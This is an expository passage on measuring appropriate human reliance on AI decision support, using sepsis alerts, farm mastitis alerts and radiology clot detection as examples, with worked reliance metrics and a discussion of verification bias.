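*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures that correspond to the fractions in the last table. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of users' wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of their right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Wording A has a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 31%, while wording B has 50% and 100%.

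Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in 10 of their 22 studies and a measure of over-reliance in 13. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that other measures describe how much people rely on an AI without showing whether they should.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's | Treats right and wrong outputs alike |
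| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer among initial disagreements | Treats good and bad switches alike |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the AI's | Doesn't show how far it should have moved |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Wrong outputs followed and right outputs rejected | Can't show whether the AI changed the user's mind |
| RAIR and RSR | Good switches and good refusals to switch | Leave out cases where the user and the AI agree at first |

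Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user's first answer already matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself. But those cases matter for alerts, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis might take an alert as confirmation and skip the blood culture. Neither RAIR nor RSR would detect this, since her answer hasn't changed. Measuring how much her belief changed and whether she ordered the culture would show it.

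Most of these measures also judge a decision by how it turned out. But following an output that is 90% likely to be right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the users' shortfall into *reliance loss*, from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, from accepting it in the wrong cases.

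In the 200-case example, the user and the AI disagree at first in 72 cases, and the AI is right in 40 of these. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 192 of the 200 cases right.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted after disagreement | 52 | 20 |
| Best possible score with that many acceptances | 180 | 172 |
| Actual score | 160 | 172 |
| Reliance loss | 12 | 20 |
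| Discrimination loss | 20 | 0 |

Wording A's users mainly need help recognising wrong outputs, while Wording B's users already recognise them and would benefit from accepting the AI's answer more often. The ideal score of 192 is probably too high, since it assumes users could detect every mistake from the available information.

This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment on law school admission questions. The researchers who ran it suspected that explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

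### Asking about the cause and the duty separately

A nurse who starts antibiotics after an alert may think the patient definitely has sepsis, or she may think the hospital requires her to act. She may also know that neither is true but judge that waiting is too dangerous. Her action alone doesn't show which reason she had, so the test needs two questions: "What is the cause of this patient's signs, and what has established it?" and "What must you do now?" The answer options should include "not yet established" and "I decide after assessing her".

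| Cause | What she must do | Likely error | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, established by the alert | She decides after assessing the patient | She takes a prediction as a confirmed cause | The claim in the heading |
| Not yet established | Start antibiotics | She takes an alert as an order | Buttons, default orders and hospital policy |
| Sepsis, established by the alert | Start antibiotics | Both | Each of these, tested separately |
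| Not yet established | She decides after assessing the patient | Neither | Nothing, unless she treats without a worthwhile test |

Testers can't infer a user's answer to one question from their answer to another. Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated a defendant's chance of re-arrest and also predicted whether the defendant would be re-arrested. No fixed rule linked the probabilities to the yes-or-no predictions.

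The questions might also remind users that the alert is uncertain. Testers can check for this by asking half the users about the cause and their duty only after they have acted. They could also skip the probability questions for some users and compare their actions with everyone else's.

### What written cases leave out

Experiments with written cases, or vignettes, can show that one wording changes beliefs more than another, but not how often staff will treat a prediction as settled at work. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most also measured brief, one-off use, so they reveal little about habits that develop over months.

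A vignette also makes people pay attention. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to identify the features the AI had highlighted before they could continue. This is a reasonable way to make sure people have read the advice, but a nurse with six patients may read only the heading. Most sepsis alerts on a ward are false, so she may also have just dealt with several false alarms. A test in which half the alerts are right would give her much more reason to take each one seriously.

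Vignettes also leave out colleagues and the medical record, so a junior doctor who rejects an alert in a test might not do so on a ward. The rest of the warning system can matter as much as the wording. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* cites evidence that the benefit depends on how alerts reach staff, when the system silences them and who has to respond.

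A hospital could use vignettes to reject clearly bad wordings and then randomly assign the rest to different wards. Staff who move between wards would see more than one version, which could make the difference between wordings look smaller than it is.

### Tracing alerts after release

Once an alert is in use, the hospital should be able to trace each one from its appearance on screen to the patient's outcome. It should record the time, the wording, who saw the alert, which confirming tests they ordered and when treatment began. It should also record the model version and threshold, because otherwise it could mistake the effect of a software change for a change in how staff respond. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends fixing the version for each release and reassessing performance after any change to the threshold.

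*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests monitoring alert volume, response times, overrides and patient outcomes. These are useful warning signs, but an override rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether users judged the alerts well unless someone establishes which alerts were right.

Pries and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2025 for mastitis alerts on nine German farms. The results may not represent all farms that use the system, because its manufacturer supplied the contact details for eight of the nine. Seven farms used the alerts as their main way of detecting mastitis, so they may have been slower to notice it in cows without an alert.

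*Verification bias* arises when the decision to check a case depends on the alert or on how ill the patient looks. In the imaginary herd, the system flags seven of the 10 sick cows. If the farmer examines only flagged cows, he finds only those seven and might conclude that the system's sensitivity is 100%, when it is actually 70%. Pries and colleagues avoided this mistake by not calculating sensitivity.

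The PPV can also be biased if staff test only some of the flagged patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts and doctors test the 200 patients who look sickest. If 80 of them have sepsis, the PPV seems to be 40%. But if only 40 of the other 800 have it, the true PPV is 12%. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* describes this problem in studies of thyroid lumps, where laboratory confirmation was generally available only for lumps that surgeons had removed. The calculation therefore left out patients whose doctors only monitored the lump, and who probably had cancer less often.

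Checking random samples of both groups solves this problem. Suppose the same hospital also has 9,000 patients without an alert, reviews 900 of them at random and finds eight with sepsis. This suggests the software missed about 80 cases in total. With 120 true alerts, its estimated sensitivity is 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%. Because the estimate is based on only eight missed cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 43% and 77%.

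### When treatment hides the answer

Treatment can remove the signs that would have shown whether an alert was right. On the German farms, farmers treated 39 cows without a diagnosis, and some of these cows might otherwise have developed mastitis. Pries and colleagues counted all 39 as false alerts, which may make the PPV too low. Leaving them out would raise it from 39% to 63%, but that would also be misleading, since many of these cows probably would not have developed mastitis. Reporting them as a separate group is better.

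A hospital can reduce the problem by taking blood cultures before the first antibiotic dose, whenever this doesn't delay treatment dangerously. Taking cultures first doesn't help with conditions that become recognisable only as they develop.

Follow-up scans have the same weakness. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one American health system. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved after treatment. Only 3.8% of patients scanned with the AI had another scan within 30 days, and doctors probably didn't choose them at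 random.

### Changes in users' habits

The same study shows how much users' responses to an AI can change after its release. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's clot detections in the first year but only 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they had begun to defer to it.

Knowing the AI's error rate would narrow the possibilities. Suppose 15 of every 100 detections are wrong. Radiologists who reject 30 must reject at least 15 correct ones, and those who reject 12 must accept at least three wrong ones. The second group could still be making better decisions overall. To find out, the hospital could ask independent radiologists to read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original diagnosis. It could then calculate how often users followed correct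 and wrong detections in each year.

Even when the rejection rate is stable, users may have different habits. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's detections, as did those who did it for 45%. Those in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the alerts and the 45% group was examining them closely. A reminder to look at the alerts might help the 8% group but would not help the 45% group.

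A hospital can also repeat its original test every year with new cases, including some the current model got wrong. If staff follow more of the wrong alerts than they did before release, and their unaided accuracy on such cases hasn't fallen, they are probably checking less.
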